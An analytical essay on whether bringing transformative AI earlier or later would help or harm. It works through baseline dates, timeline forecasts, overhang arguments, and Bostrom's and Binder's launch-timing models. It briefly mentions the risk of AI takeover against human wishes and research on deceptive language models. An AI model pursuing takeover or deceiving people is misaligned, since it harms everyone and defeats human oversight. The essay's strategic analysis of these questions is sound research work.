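# Would earlier transformative AI help or harm? How the answer depends on the date it is measured against

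## What it means to say that earlier AI would help or harm

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No one has built it yet, and forecasts of its arrival differ by decades. People who work on AI policy and AI safety disagree about whether it would be better for it to arrive early or late. Many think an early arrival is dangerous because it leaves less time to learn how to control powerful systems and to pass laws about them. Others see advantages in an early arrival, for example that the AI would probably come from American companies, whereas AI that arrives in the 2040s might well come from China.

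"Earlier" means earlier than some other date, which people on both sides often leave out. The baseline date, or counterfactual arrival date, is when transformative AI would arrive without the action someone is judging, such as a ban on chip exports, the founding of a company or a decision to keep a research method secret. The shift is how many months or years the action moves arrival away from that date.

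Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated milestone. Writers call them "short" or "long", but these words mean little unless the writer gives a number of years, since ten years is short to some and long to others. Takeoff is the period between the arrival of AI that automates AI research and the arrival of AI far more capable than human experts. It can be fast or slow regardless of the year it starts.

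### The exchange of early 2023

In February 2023, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". He considered whether AGI would arrive soon or late, and whether the takeoff from the first AGI to its more powerful successors would be slow or fast. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the "safest quadrant" of these four combinations was AGI arriving soon with a slow takeoff.

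Altman argued that an early arrival seemed easier to coordinate and would leave less of an overhang, meaning unused hardware or methods that allow a sudden jump in capability once development resumes. He reasoned that less overhang would probably make takeoff slower, which would give researchers time to solve the safety problem by experiment and give society time to adapt. He did not say how many years he meant by "short".

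An obvious objection is that AGI could come late and then take off slowly, which would give people more time beforehand and no less time during takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay from later in 2023 by two writers outside OpenAI, grants this. The essay tries to make the best case for Altman's view without endorsing it, and argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. Only a handful of companies then worked at the frontier, all of them Western by the writers' count, and most acknowledged the dangers. They might agree to slow down during the riskiest period, whereas a later group could be larger, more international and less careful.

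The essay's argument also depends on a second premise, that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can then study very powerful systems directly and governments can respond to harms they can see. If so, it may be worth giving up some time before takeoff to gain a smaller amount during it. One reader of the essay guessed that a pause in development would add about six months before takeoff and remove about three months during it. By that estimate, a pause is a net loss only if time during takeoff is worth more than twice as much as time before it. Another reader guessed that it is worth ten times as much for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Neither reader offered data, and whether a pause helps depends on these numbers.

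Commenters on *Steelmanning OpenAI's short timelines slow takeoff goal*, a forum post, weighed another year of alignment research against another year of hardware overhang, the build-up of hardware that developers aren't yet using. One commenter called the overhang an "economic certainty" but doubted the value of the research, arguing that nobody in 2013 could have known that language models would become the most powerful systems. "Certainty" is too strong, because unused hardware builds up only if chip-makers keep up production while developers slow down. If chip factories slowed down too, the overhang would be smaller.

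Other readers distrusted the whole argument. One replied to the essay that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology, and a company can at most hurry the start. If that is right, a company that hurries may end up with both AGI soon and a fast takeoff, which nobody in the exchange wanted. An early reader of Altman's statement suspected that he was justifying what he already wanted to do, and thought the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI closer and made coordination worse. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. A motive to go fast doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to want support for the premises from someone without that motive.

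A separate, shorter post by Altman prompted *Are short timelines actually bad?*, which appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where AI safety researchers debate. Its author complained that nearly everyone in the AI risk community took short timelines to be bad and that hardly anyone had discussed the question seriously. In favor of short timelines, the author thought that China might have been a bigger player in the language model boom if it had come ten years later, and that coordination is much harder between countries than within one. Computing also gets cheaper every year, so the longer companies wait before spending heavily, the larger the overhang. The leading companies of 2023 seemed to the author to respect safety more than expected, and others might be shamed into following them.

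The author argued against speed by pointing to research that doesn't depend on powerful systems. People studying the inner workings of neural networks were using models small enough to run on a laptop. Each result in this research builds on earlier ones, so adding many new researchers cannot make up for lost years. The author also cited an estimate that the field of technical safety was growing by 28 percent a year, and argued that it needed time to keep growing. Some experiments did require capable systems, but models at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, were already good enough for studying deception.

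The author thought that slowing progress in 2023 would be good, was less sure about stopping it completely for five years, and thought that preventing the founding of OpenAI and DeepMind, had that been possible, would probably have been a mistake. These judgments are consistent. Companies founded in the 2010s started heavy investment when, in the author's view, an early start made for a gentler takeoff. By 2023 the author believed that takeoff had begun, and from then on faster progress left fewer of the valuable months.

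One commenter on the LessWrong post accepted much of the reasoning but thought the opposite corner of Altman's square, long timelines with a fast takeoff, looked safest. This commenter mainly feared an unsolved technical problem, which more years before AGI would help with, and competitive pressure to release unsafe systems, which a slow takeoff would make worse. Another noted that the overhang argument favours only faster spending, so someone could accept it and still want companies to publish fewer of their methods.

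Another commenter asked for finer concepts than "shorter timelines" and "slower takeoffs", because the effects of an earlier arrival depend on the baseline. "The point about China seems important if the baseline is 30 years", the commenter wrote, but much less so if it is 10 (2053 and 2033, counting from 2023). The commenter who favoured a fast takeoff replied that American companies led China by several years and one another by much less, so a race between companies was the more immediate worry. Later measurements mostly put the lead over China at months. These were opinions in a comment thread, with no figures to support them, but the point about the baseline holds however large the American lead was, because it concerns what the claim means.

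### Two shifts of the same size

Suppose one action moves the arrival of transformative AI from 2055 to 2050, and another moves it from 2032 to 2027. Counted from the end of 2026, the first removes five of 29 years of preparation, about a sixth, while the second removes five of six. A safety method that needs three more years of work would be ready in time for an arrival in 2032, 2050 or 2055, but not for one in 2027.

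The shifts also differ in how they affect the American lead. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives rough estimates based on when AI research is fully automated. If that happens by the end of 2027, transformative AI will very likely come from the United States. If it happens by 2035, the United States will probably still be ahead, with a substantial chance that China is instead. By 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead. On these estimates, moving arrival from 2032 to 2027 makes an American lead somewhat more likely. A move from 2055 to 2050 would change little, assuming the two countries stay level after 2045. With a distant baseline, the 2023 comment's point about China therefore matters only if the shift is long enough to bring arrival back into years when the United States still leads.

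Some effects hardly depend on the baseline. In either case, people get the technology's benefits five years sooner and spend five fewer years exposed to any disasters it would prevent.

### Three questions that people run together

A person can forecast when transformative AI will arrive without any opinion about whether that date is a good one. In 2023, Altman called an early AGI with a slow takeoff the safest combination. He later predicted roughly the same combination, guessing, as TIME reported, that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less", with a "long continuation" before superintelligence. That prediction could come true even if the combination were dangerous.

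Deciding which arrival dates to prepare for takes more than a forecast, because people can do more about some dates than about others. Forethought uses "leverage" to mean the impact a person or group can expect to have if AI arrives at a given time. For example, explaining AI risk to high-school students achieves little if AI research is fully automated in 2027 but could achieve a good deal if that happens in 2045. Detailed plans that use only existing safety techniques are most valuable if the date is 2027. A sensible planner multiplies the probability of each date by the leverage available at it, and so may prepare for a date that isn't the most likely one.

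*Timelines to what?*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same idea to personal choices. It recommends estimating when people will make the most important decisions about AI, as a spread of dates with more weight on those where one has more influence. In its example, a student could take a master's degree in public policy in 2027 and 2028, which would make them 40 percent more effective in each year from 2029 to 2036. If the student achieves nothing while studying and counts only the years to 2036, the degree is worth taking when less than about 29 percent of the weighted decisions fall in 2027 and 2028. At 29 percent, a 40 percent gain on the remaining 71 percent roughly makes up for the two lost years. The calculation helps the student plan around these dates, but does not address whether anyone should change them.

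Asking whether moving the date would be good means comparing two futures that differ because of an action. Evidence about dates can mislead here. Forethought expects a slower takeoff if AI arrives late, partly because late arrival would be a sign that each improvement is hard to make. Altman expected a slower takeoff if AI arrives soon, because a smaller overhang would have built up. These claims partly answer different questions, though they look contradictory. Forethought's reason treats a late date as evidence about the technology. A moratorium that delayed AI by ten years wouldn't make any improvement harder, so this reason for expecting a slow takeoff wouldn't apply.

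OpenAI has since left open, in *AI progress and recommendations*, whether the whole field should slow down as it nears systems that can improve themselves, and it hopes safety research will help decide. A person can think AI will arrive by 2030, spend a career preparing for that, and still support such a slowdown.

### Whose interest counts

An earlier date can have strategic value for one party and none for another. The US government might gain if AI arrives while American companies are ahead, in which case the Chinese government would lose. An analyst who counts only the American side can call the earlier date valuable without showing that it is good for people in general.

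The LessWrong author's point about China was instead that a lead could help safety, because a single country can coordinate its companies more easily than two rivals can coordinate with each other, and has more time to experiment before it must deal with the rival. On that argument, a lead is useful only if the leader uses it to be cautious. Someone who wants American dominance for its own sake also wants the lead, but would regard using it that way as a waste.

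For people now alive, waiting could do serious harm. If transformative AI arrives in 2032 rather than 2027, a patient it could have cured may die in the meantime. The same people also face the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, and the risk that the first government or company to develop transformative AI will misuse it.

People who care mainly about the long-run future count everyone who might live over many thousands of years, so a delay of a few years matters very little to them. Suppose that bringing AI forward by five years adds one percentage point to the chance of a takeover that ends human civilisation. With a possible future of a million years at stake, the added risk is an expected loss of ten thousand years, in exchange for getting AI five years sooner. A sick person of seventy might reasonably accept the same odds, because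 they could die before the later date.

Who governs the future also matters on this scale. Altman's statement names both misaligned AI and an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence as possible sources of grievous harm. Forethought expects authoritarian countries to control more of the future if AI comes late, and counts that against a late arrival. It also sees a benefit in a late arrival, because society would have more time to prepare for the other problems that advanced AI brings. A Chinese official, or a European official with doubts about Washington, could accept the forecast of who will lead but disagree about how good or bad that would be.

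Judging a claim that earlier AI would help or harm starts with choosing a baseline date and describing the shift from it. The next step is to weigh the preparation lost or gained against the downsides of waiting. The third step is to estimate which country would lead at each date, how valuable its lead would be and to whom, and how rivals would respond. A verdict for particular years requires combining all of these results.

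## Choosing the baseline date and describing the shift

### Stating a baseline

A baseline date has to be tied to a specific event, because the same people can give dates decades apart for different milestones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put such machines to work. A survey one year earlier gave 2060 and 2164. The wording of the question can also move answers about a single milestone by 10 to 15 years.

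Other methods give earlier dates. Prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power put AGI in the 2030s, according to Sarma and colleagues. Estimates on Metaculus, a forecasting site, fell from about 50 years away to about five, counted from 2025. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI between 2027 and 2030. The newsletter Multiplier, where *Timelines to what?* first appeared, relies on a forecast by the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who gives roughly a 25 percent chance that AI will fully automate AI research by September 2028 and a 50 percent chance by March 2031.

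How much a one-year shift matters depends heavily on which of these dates it is measured against. The last column gives the time from the end of 2026 to each date.

| Milestone | Forecast | One year as a share of the time left |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | 25% chance by September 2028 (Greenblatt) | more than half |
| AI fully automates AI research | 50% chance by March 2031 (Greenblatt) | about a quarter |
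| AGI, by Metaculus's criteria | about 2030 | about 30% |
| Machines outperform humans at every task | 2047 (survey median) | about 5% |
| Full automation of labour | 2116 (survey median) | about 1% |

None of these milestones is the same as transformative AI. Someone who uses March 2031 as the baseline for transformative AI assumes that the world will change as soon as AI can do AI research, and should say so.

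What counts as a "short" timeline has also changed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls that before ChatGPT it could mean 10 or 20 years. By contrast, Multiplier's calculations put everything after 2036 in the most distant group of dates.

An analyst who works only from a single date, such as the median, will also miss how an action's effect depends on when automation would otherwise happen. Suppose an action would bring the automation of AI research forward by one year, whenever it was going to happen. If Greenblatt's probability rises evenly between his two dates, it rises by ten percentage points a year, so the action raises the chance of automation by September 2028 from 25 to about 35 percent. But few actions would bring every possible date forward by the same amount. A chip factory that takes three years to build has no effect if automation comes in 2028, but may have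 its full effect if automation comes in 2040.

Some important decisions about AI also come after the milestone. Greenblatt has endorsed a rough estimate that places 15 percent of the decisions' total importance before 2029, 25 percent from 2029 to 2032, 20 percent from 2033 to 2036, and 40 percent later. He thinks AI is as likely as not to automate AI research by March 2031, yet he places most of that importance after 2032. On his view, an earlier arrival would give people less time to prepare for those later decisions, but people would still make some of them.

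An analyst must also specify what the baseline holds fixed. Any forecast contains guesses about what companies and governments will do. If a forecaster expects every large AI company to raise its spending in 2027, the forecast date already includes the effect of each company's increase. To judge whether one company should go ahead, the analyst has to remove its increase from the forecast and estimate what the others would do without it. Otherwise the increase seems to have no effect, because the analyst is comparing the forecast with itself.

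A shift of one year can matter even when forecasts differ by decades, because the uncertainty applies to both of the futures being compared. Similarly, a treatment can add a year to a patient's life even though nobody knows when the patient will die.

### Describing the shift

People often argue that speeding up AI does little harm if someone else would soon have done the same work. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, disputes this with the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a language model to write out its reasoning step by step. It reports that a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it became public and companies began training models to use it. It argues that this delay slowed progress drastically.

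A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disagreed, arguing that the delay had almost no effect on timelines. The commenter thought that anyone who wanted a model to do mathematics would have tried the trick, that people inside the companies had discussed it many times, and that it caught on when models became good enough to use it. Someone could check how much models from before 2022 gained from writing out their steps. If they gained little, earlier publication would have shifted timelines very little.

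The cause of a shift therefore affects how long it lasts. Another company may find the same algorithm within months, whereas new chip factories take years to build. Some causes work by influencing what other people do. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, defends publishing what existing systems can and can't do, even though this may attract investment. Estimating the size of that shift would require knowing how much investors learn from the publications and how much more they then spend.

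The size of the shift also depends on who acts. One commenter on Conjecture's post considered safety researchers whose projects happen to make AI more capable. If they are 1 percent of all AI researchers and advance capabilities a tenth as much as they would by working on capabilities directly, they supply a thousandth of the field's research progress, or about nine hours for each year of work. The commenter attributed less than 30 percent of progress toward AI to research and the rest to better chips, experience with products, and more trained people, which reduces the shift to under three hours a year. The commenter noted that some people believe good alignment work advances capabilities ten times as much as direct work does. On that belief, the same researchers would shift the date by up to 11 days a year.

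A shift can also change the path to AGI without changing its arrival date. Another commenter imagined that AGI would come in exactly X years, and that pressing a button would deliver half of the remaining research at once, followed by a pause of X/2 years. AGI would still arrive on the original date, but people would have lived with much more capable systems in the meantime. In the commenter's opposite case, the only step left before AGI is using up an overhang, so doing that a year sooner brings AGI a year sooner.

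A claim that covers all this might be that if one American company doubles its 2027 training budget while its rivals keep to their plans, AI will fully automate AI research six months before a median date of March 2031, with most of those six months cut from 2027 and 2028. A critic can then separately dispute the budget's effect, the assumption about rivals or the six months.

### How much of a shift survives

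Conjecture's staff drew AI capability as an exponential curve and warned that even a small early push could bring dangerous AI much closer. Commenters objected that exponential growth doesn't work this way. If capability C grows at a rate proportional to itself, so that dC/dt = kC, then C(t) = C₀eᵏᵗ, and multiplying C by some factor m at any moment brings every later milestone forward by ln(m)/k. A doubling saves one doubling time, whenever it happens. "Exponentials are memoryless", as one commenter on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* put it, so a one-year advance stays a one-year advance. The "small" push on Conjecture's graph looked large by the end because it already equalled between a third and a half of the progress still to come. Conjecture replied that the graph was only an illustration, and that people near the bottom of the curve can't easily see how big a push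 is.

A year's head start remains a year on any curve, exponential or not, where the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached. The head start shrinks if speed also depends on something that changes with the calendar date, such as the growth of the chip supply.

Another commenter in the thread made this second case. It was apparently Christiano, since the comment defends in the first person an argument that the post had quoted from him. He found it very plausible that making AI look one year more advanced in 2023 would bring the final date forward by only half a year. Investors increase their spending gradually, and it takes time to train engineers, improve chips and build products. More impressive AI speeds up these steps, but by less than a year.

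Half of the lost year is therefore regained later, when dangerous AI is closer and Christiano expects time to be more useful. As in the 2023 estimate for a pause, the loss and the gain balance if late time is worth twice as much as early time. In general, if a fraction s of the shift survives, late time must be worth 1/(1 − s) times as much as early time to break even. If 80 percent survives, it must be worth five times as much. If the whole shift survives, no time is regained, so no ratio is high enough. The rough 2023 estimates of the relative value of time before and during takeoff therefore can't show whether the shift helps or harms without an estimate of s.

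Christiano guessed that if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, rather than OpenAI releasing it in 2020, the field might have reached its early-2023 level in about 2018. The ten-year lead would have shrunk to five years, and progress from GPT-3 to the systems of early 2023 would have taken eight years instead of three. The world would have had more time to respond to a visible risk, and researchers would have done more good safety work.

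Christiano thought that faster progress had probably been good until around GPT-3 and harmful on balance since then. He reasoned that time in the early years had been worth little because hardly anyone could do useful safety research, while time in 2023 was worth much more. Conjecture's staff agreed that the effect had gone from good to harmful, but put the change at about GPT-2. Christiano allowed that he might later change his mind about 2023 if good safety work turned out to need systems that did not yet exist. In an earlier conversation, which the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy published as *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group, University of California* (2015), he was highly uncertain whether speeding up AI would raise or lower existential risk.

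The figure of one half is a guess, and people have defended both higher and lower values. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists reasons people give for going fast, including that speeding up now may make later progress "correspondingly slower". Taken literally, this means none of the shift survives.

A researcher at AI Impacts, replying to Christiano, described some simple models of technological progress. In one, a background trend sets the pace and new systems only fall a little above or below it, so a big advance this year makes no difference to what comes later. In another, advances arrive at random and build on one another, so a big advance permanently brings forward everything after it. The researcher's best guess was that inventors draw on a limited stock of possible advances, so using one up early leaves fewer for later and part of the shift remains. When the researcher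 and colleagues looked at data on AI and other technologies, a large advance did not seem to slow later progress, which counts against Christiano's figure of one half. But the data set was small, the work was unpublished, and the researcher said that nobody had done rigorous statistics on it.

### A calculation for the takeoff period

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a mathematical model in which one can trace a shift from cause to effect. His main subject is the risk that competing companies create. The model covers only takeoff, from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, a figure Gan borrows from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

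A company in the model devotes a share x of its computing power K to making AI more capable. Progress at each moment is proportional to the square root of xK, so a company needs four times the computing to go twice as fast. It also speeds up as AI improves, since AI helps with the research. K doubles every six months whatever the company does. If x₀ is the full-speed share of 50 percent, the length of takeoff in months, T, follows from

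e^(γT) = 1 + √(x₀/x) × (e^(18γ) − 1), with γ = (ln 2)/12.

If the company halves its research share to 25 percent, takeoff lasts 22.1 months instead of 18, a delay of 4.1 months. Speed depends on the square root of computing, so half the computing still gives 71 percent of the speed. With a constant supply of computing, takeoff would last about 25.5 months. The delay is shorter than that because the supply grows, so a slower company has more computing when it reaches each later stage. In the formula, e^(18γ) is 2.83. Subtracting one gives 1.83, multiplying by √2 gives 2.59, and adding one gives 3.59, a level that research capacity reaches after 22.1 months.

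In Gan's equations, AI progressing at full speed gets halfway up the capability scale after about 15 months and covers the rest in three. With the research share halved, it reaches the midpoint after 18.8 months and needs another 3.3. Of the 4.1 extra months, about 3.7 come before the midpoint and 0.4 after it. A constant cut in research therefore adds very little time with the most capable systems, and saving the cut for the end would add more.

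Under the same equations, if companies entered takeoff with the first month's progress already made, they would finish only about 0.37 months, or 11 days, early. They would skip the month with the least computing power, and by the end of takeoff the same research takes much less than a month. Skipping the last month would save the whole month. The 37 percent is fairly close to Christiano's guess of half for the same question, but it doesn't confirm his guess, because Gan assumes what Christiano argues for, which is that one input grows over time regardless of how fast research goes.

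The 4.1-month figure depends on the same assumption. If investors bought fewer chips once research slowed, the delay would be longer. Since Gan takes the start of takeoff as given, a company can't use his figures to estimate how much it would delay AI by cutting research before takeoff begins.

### Early worlds and hurried worlds

Neither a moratorium nor a push to speed up AI would change how hard it is to build. The most common mistake in comparing arrival dates is to overlook this and treat a world where AI happens to come early as a guide to one where someone makes it come early.

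Forecasters rightly treat early progress as evidence about the technology. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that AI could complete much longer software engineering (SWE) tasks than expected when the results were easy to check. These tasks were around 20 times longer than those AI could manage on a standard set of tests, rather than the expected four times or so. The paper concludes that AI was further along than it had seemed, and for that reason also predicts faster progress that year. If AI had instead got further along because an investor paid for a large training run a year ahead of schedule, its progress would be much weaker evidence that the next steps are easy.

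A made-up example shows how large the error can be. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. If it is easy, it arrives in 2030 and has a 60 percent chance of a fast takeoff. If it is hard, it arrives in 2045 and the chance is 20 percent. The overall chance of a fast takeoff is therefore 40 percent. Someone who sees AI arrive in 2030 learns that it was easy and should raise the estimate to 60 percent. Now suppose a government spends enough to bring AI about by 2030 in either case. The arrival date then carries no information about difficulty, and the chance of a fast takeoff stays at 40 percent. Statisticians write the first quantity as P(fast | 2030) and the second as P(fast | do(2030)). Someone who compared the scenarios for 2030 and 2045 would wrongly conclude that the government had raised the risk by 40 points.

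The spending might still affect takeoff in some other way. Sam Altman's argument that an early start leaves a smaller overhang is about what acting would cause, so it would still hold after this correction if its premises are true. But its supporters have to show that effect directly, because a forecast in which early dates and slow takeoffs are correlated doesn't establish it.

The problem affects most comparisons between "short-timeline" and "long-timeline" scenarios, since their writers usually design them for other purposes. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes a slow and a fast path to AGI so that readers can work out which one the world is on. Its slow path is the slowest its author can make a good case for. That path requires many disappointments at once, and a government that delayed AI by law would cause few of them.

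Such scenarios are still useful if one goes through their differences one by one. Multiplier, drawing on Greenblatt, gives several reasons why safety work may achieve more if AI comes soon. One is that fewer people will have started on the problem by then, which would be just as true if someone sped AI up. Another is that people probably already know the general techniques developers will use, but this applies less well to AI that has been sped up. AI that arrives in 2028 unaided very likely needed only today's techniques, whereas AI that a crash programme brings forward from 2045 to 2040 may well rely on techniques no one has thought of yet.

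The same applies to estimates of national leads, including Forethought's for 2027, 2035 and 2045. A forecaster might give China better odds in 2045 because it will have had time to build chip factories, and a deliberate delay would also give it that time. Or the forecaster might reason that if AI arrives that late, it must depend on ideas that today's leading companies lack. A delay would not change which ideas AI depends on, so the American lead might survive it better than the forecast implies.

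Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters how their dates would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices, because officials can't tell from a bare probability how their decisions would change it. The answers can still be misleading, because governments are more likely to agree to a pause if AI already looks close and dangerous. A forecaster asked when AI will arrive "if there is a pause" may therefore give an earlier date than for a world without one, even while believing that pauses cause delay. The question should specify a pause that begins for reasons unrelated to the state of AI, such as one decided by a coin toss.

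## Weighing preparation time against the cost of waiting

Suppose a single authority controls all AI development, so it has no rivals to race and can choose when transformative AI arrives. If it goes ahead early, the AI may cause a catastrophe that a few more years of safety research would have prevented. If it waits, people whom good AI might have saved will die of ordinary disease, and possibly in pandemics or a nuclear war.

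In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk. State risk accumulates with the time spent in a condition, such as living with large nuclear arsenals on alert. Step risk comes from making a transition, such as switching on the first superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and does not depend directly on how long people wait before making it. Waiting adds to state risk, and it lowers step risk only if people use the time to make the transition safer.

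### A model with one best date

A model that Binder published in 2021 needs only three numbers. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes it as a minimalist way of trading accumulated background risk against the one-off risk of superintelligence. Let m be the background hazard, the yearly rate at which disasters unrelated to AI would end civilisation. Let p₀ be the chance that AI ends it if the authority launches AI today, and let s be the yearly rate at which safety work shrinks that chance. For AI to go well after t years, civilisation has to survive until then, and the launch has to succeed. The chance of both is

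P(t) = e^(−mt) × (1 − p₀e^(−st)).

Write p for p₀e^(−st), the AI risk that remains at time t. A short further delay costs a fraction m of the chance of a good outcome, and it raises the chance of a successful launch, 1 − p, by a fraction sp/(1 − p). The two balance when

p/(1 − p) = m/s.

The left side is the odds that the launch fails. The authority should wait while these odds are above m/s and launch once they have fallen that far, which happens at

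t* = (1/s) × ln[p₀(m + s)/m].

If this comes out at zero or below, the authority should launch at once.

This example uses invented numbers, with an AI risk of 20 percent today and safety progress of 10 percent a year. The table shows the chance of a good outcome for different arrival dates, with a low and a high background hazard.

| Years until arrival | Good outcome, m = 0.5% a year | Good outcome, m = 2% a year |
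|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 82.8% | 80.3% |
| 5 | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| 14 | 88.6% | 71.9% |
| 25 | 86.8% | 59.7% |
| 30 | 85.2% | 54.3% |

With the low hazard, the best date is a little over 14 years away, when the AI risk has fallen to just under 5 percent. If AI would otherwise arrive in five years, bringing it forward does harm. If it would otherwise arrive in 30 years, each year it is brought forward helps until arrival is about 14 years away, and each year beyond that reduces the gain. Arrival in five years is about as good as arrival in 30, so moving it from 30 years to two would leave people worse off.

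Two people with the same values and the same view of AI risk can therefore disagree about whether to speed up AI just because they use different baseline dates. The background hazard matters just as much. If that hazard is 2 percent a year, the best date is less than two years away, and someone with a five-year baseline should want AI slightly sooner.

Waiting is worthwhile only if safety work progresses fast enough. With the low hazard, if safety work reduced AI risk by 2 percent a year instead of 10, the best date would be today. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks, and tends to increase it if not. That comparison leaves out the rate of safety progress. Suppose the other risks add up to 0.5 percent a year, or about 39 percent over a century. If AI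 carries a 50 percent risk and safety work removes only a thousandth of it each year, delay does more harm than good, even though AI is the larger danger. If AI carries a 10 percent risk and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, the best date is about seven years away, despite the greater risk from other causes.

The model also assumes that the background hazard is constant and independent of AI. Weaker AI systems could raise it before transformative AI arrives, for example by helping people make biological weapons. Speeding up all of AI would then bring forward both the start and the end of this dangerous period. The rule for a short delay still works if the hazard and the rate of safety progress are those at the date in question, but there may no longer be a single best date.

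Another simplifying assumption is that safety improves as time passes. If researchers learned about safety only by working with more capable systems, reaching those systems more slowly would teach them nothing extra, and the case for delay would disappear. The 2023 disagreement about the value of time before and during takeoff was largely about this assumption.

### Counting only people now alive

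Bostrom's 2026 paper adopts a person-affecting standard, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. It also sets aside considerations that most educated people would find exotic, such as whether we live in a simulation. The cost of waiting is much higher by this standard because ordinary deaths count in full, and about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year.

His simplest comparison is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would cut death rates at every age to those of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any x below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of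 life, the limit on x would be 33 percent.

Hardly anyone proposes never building superintelligence, and Bostrom then asks how long to wait. His timing formula closely resembles Binder's, but its hazard is an individual's chance of dying, 2.5 percent a year. If the AI risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait is about eight months, compared with 14 years in the worked case above. The best time to stop waiting is when the AI risk has fallen to about 19 percent, rather than 5 percent as in the earlier case.

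The best wait lengthens as the starting risk rises, from 9.4 years at 50 percent to 15.5 years at 95 percent. Faster safety progress can shorten the wait because the risk soon becomes small. If the risk starts at 50 percent and halves every year, the best wait is 3.9 years. Very slow progress also favours an early launch, since people would die while waiting for little improvement in safety. The best wait is longest when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but still worth waiting for.

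Bostrom then adds three assumptions, some of which lengthen the best wait while others shorten it. In the 20 percent case, discounting future years at 3 percent lengthens the wait from eight months to 2.6 years, because centuries of extra life count for less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best wait falls to zero. If people also value each additional year less the longer they live, it rises to 1.1 years. In the 50 percent case, the best wait ranges from 6.7 to 11.3 years under the same changes. With all three assumptions, people who start at 50 percent would launch when the risk was still 21 percent.

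The best launch date differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore favour an earlier launch. He thinks caring about relatives changes little, because grandparents who would wait for their grandchildren's sake are roughly balanced by grandchildren who would hurry for their grandparents' sake.

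### Reaching AGI sooner and then pausing

The authority in these calculations can launch AGI on any date, but in reality nobody can build it yet. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into two phases. Phase 1 runs from now until someone could deploy AGI. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that point and full deployment.

He expects safety research to go much faster at the start of Phase 2, because researchers can then test the actual system under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work, instead of guessing what the first AGI will look like. Progress slows again once the easiest problems are solved, which doesn't take long. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause and 25 percent a year for the next year. It then falls by 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, the same rate as in Phase 1, and by 2 percent a year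 after that.

The results depend on these rates, which are assumptions. A pause of 1.3 years cuts the risk almost in half, while in Phase 1, at 5 percent a year, the same cut would take more than 12 years.

The next table gives Bostrom's results for safety progress of 5 percent a year in Phase 1. For each starting risk, it shows the best pause if the date of AGI is fixed, and the best launch date if people can also make AGI arrive sooner.

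| AGI by default | 50% risk: best pause | 50% risk: best launch date | 95% risk: best pause | 95% risk: best launch date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1.3 years | in 1.3 years | 6.3 years | in 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 1.3 years | in 1.3 years | 5.0 years | in 10 years |
| In 10 years | 1.3 years | in 1.3 years | 1.3 years | in 10 years |
| In 20 years | 11 months | in 1.3 years | 1.3 years | in 10 years |

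At a starting risk of 50 percent, the best plan is to get AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, whether AGI would otherwise have taken five years or 20. The same holds at a starting risk of 20 percent. After the part of the pause when risk falls quickly, another year would lower a risk of 26 percent by only 1.3 percentage points, while 2.5 percent of the population would die during that year.

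At 95 percent, the best launch is about ten years away, so whether deployment should come earlier or later than AGI's default arrival depends on when that is. If AGI would arrive in five years, deployment should come five years later than that, and if it would arrive in 20, ten years earlier.

Bostrom sums up the usual result as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but he doubts that anyone can do much about the length of Phase 1, which depends on technical difficulty and on investment driven by competition. He thinks company leaders or officials may have more choice about a pause, and that small changes to the pause probably matter more.

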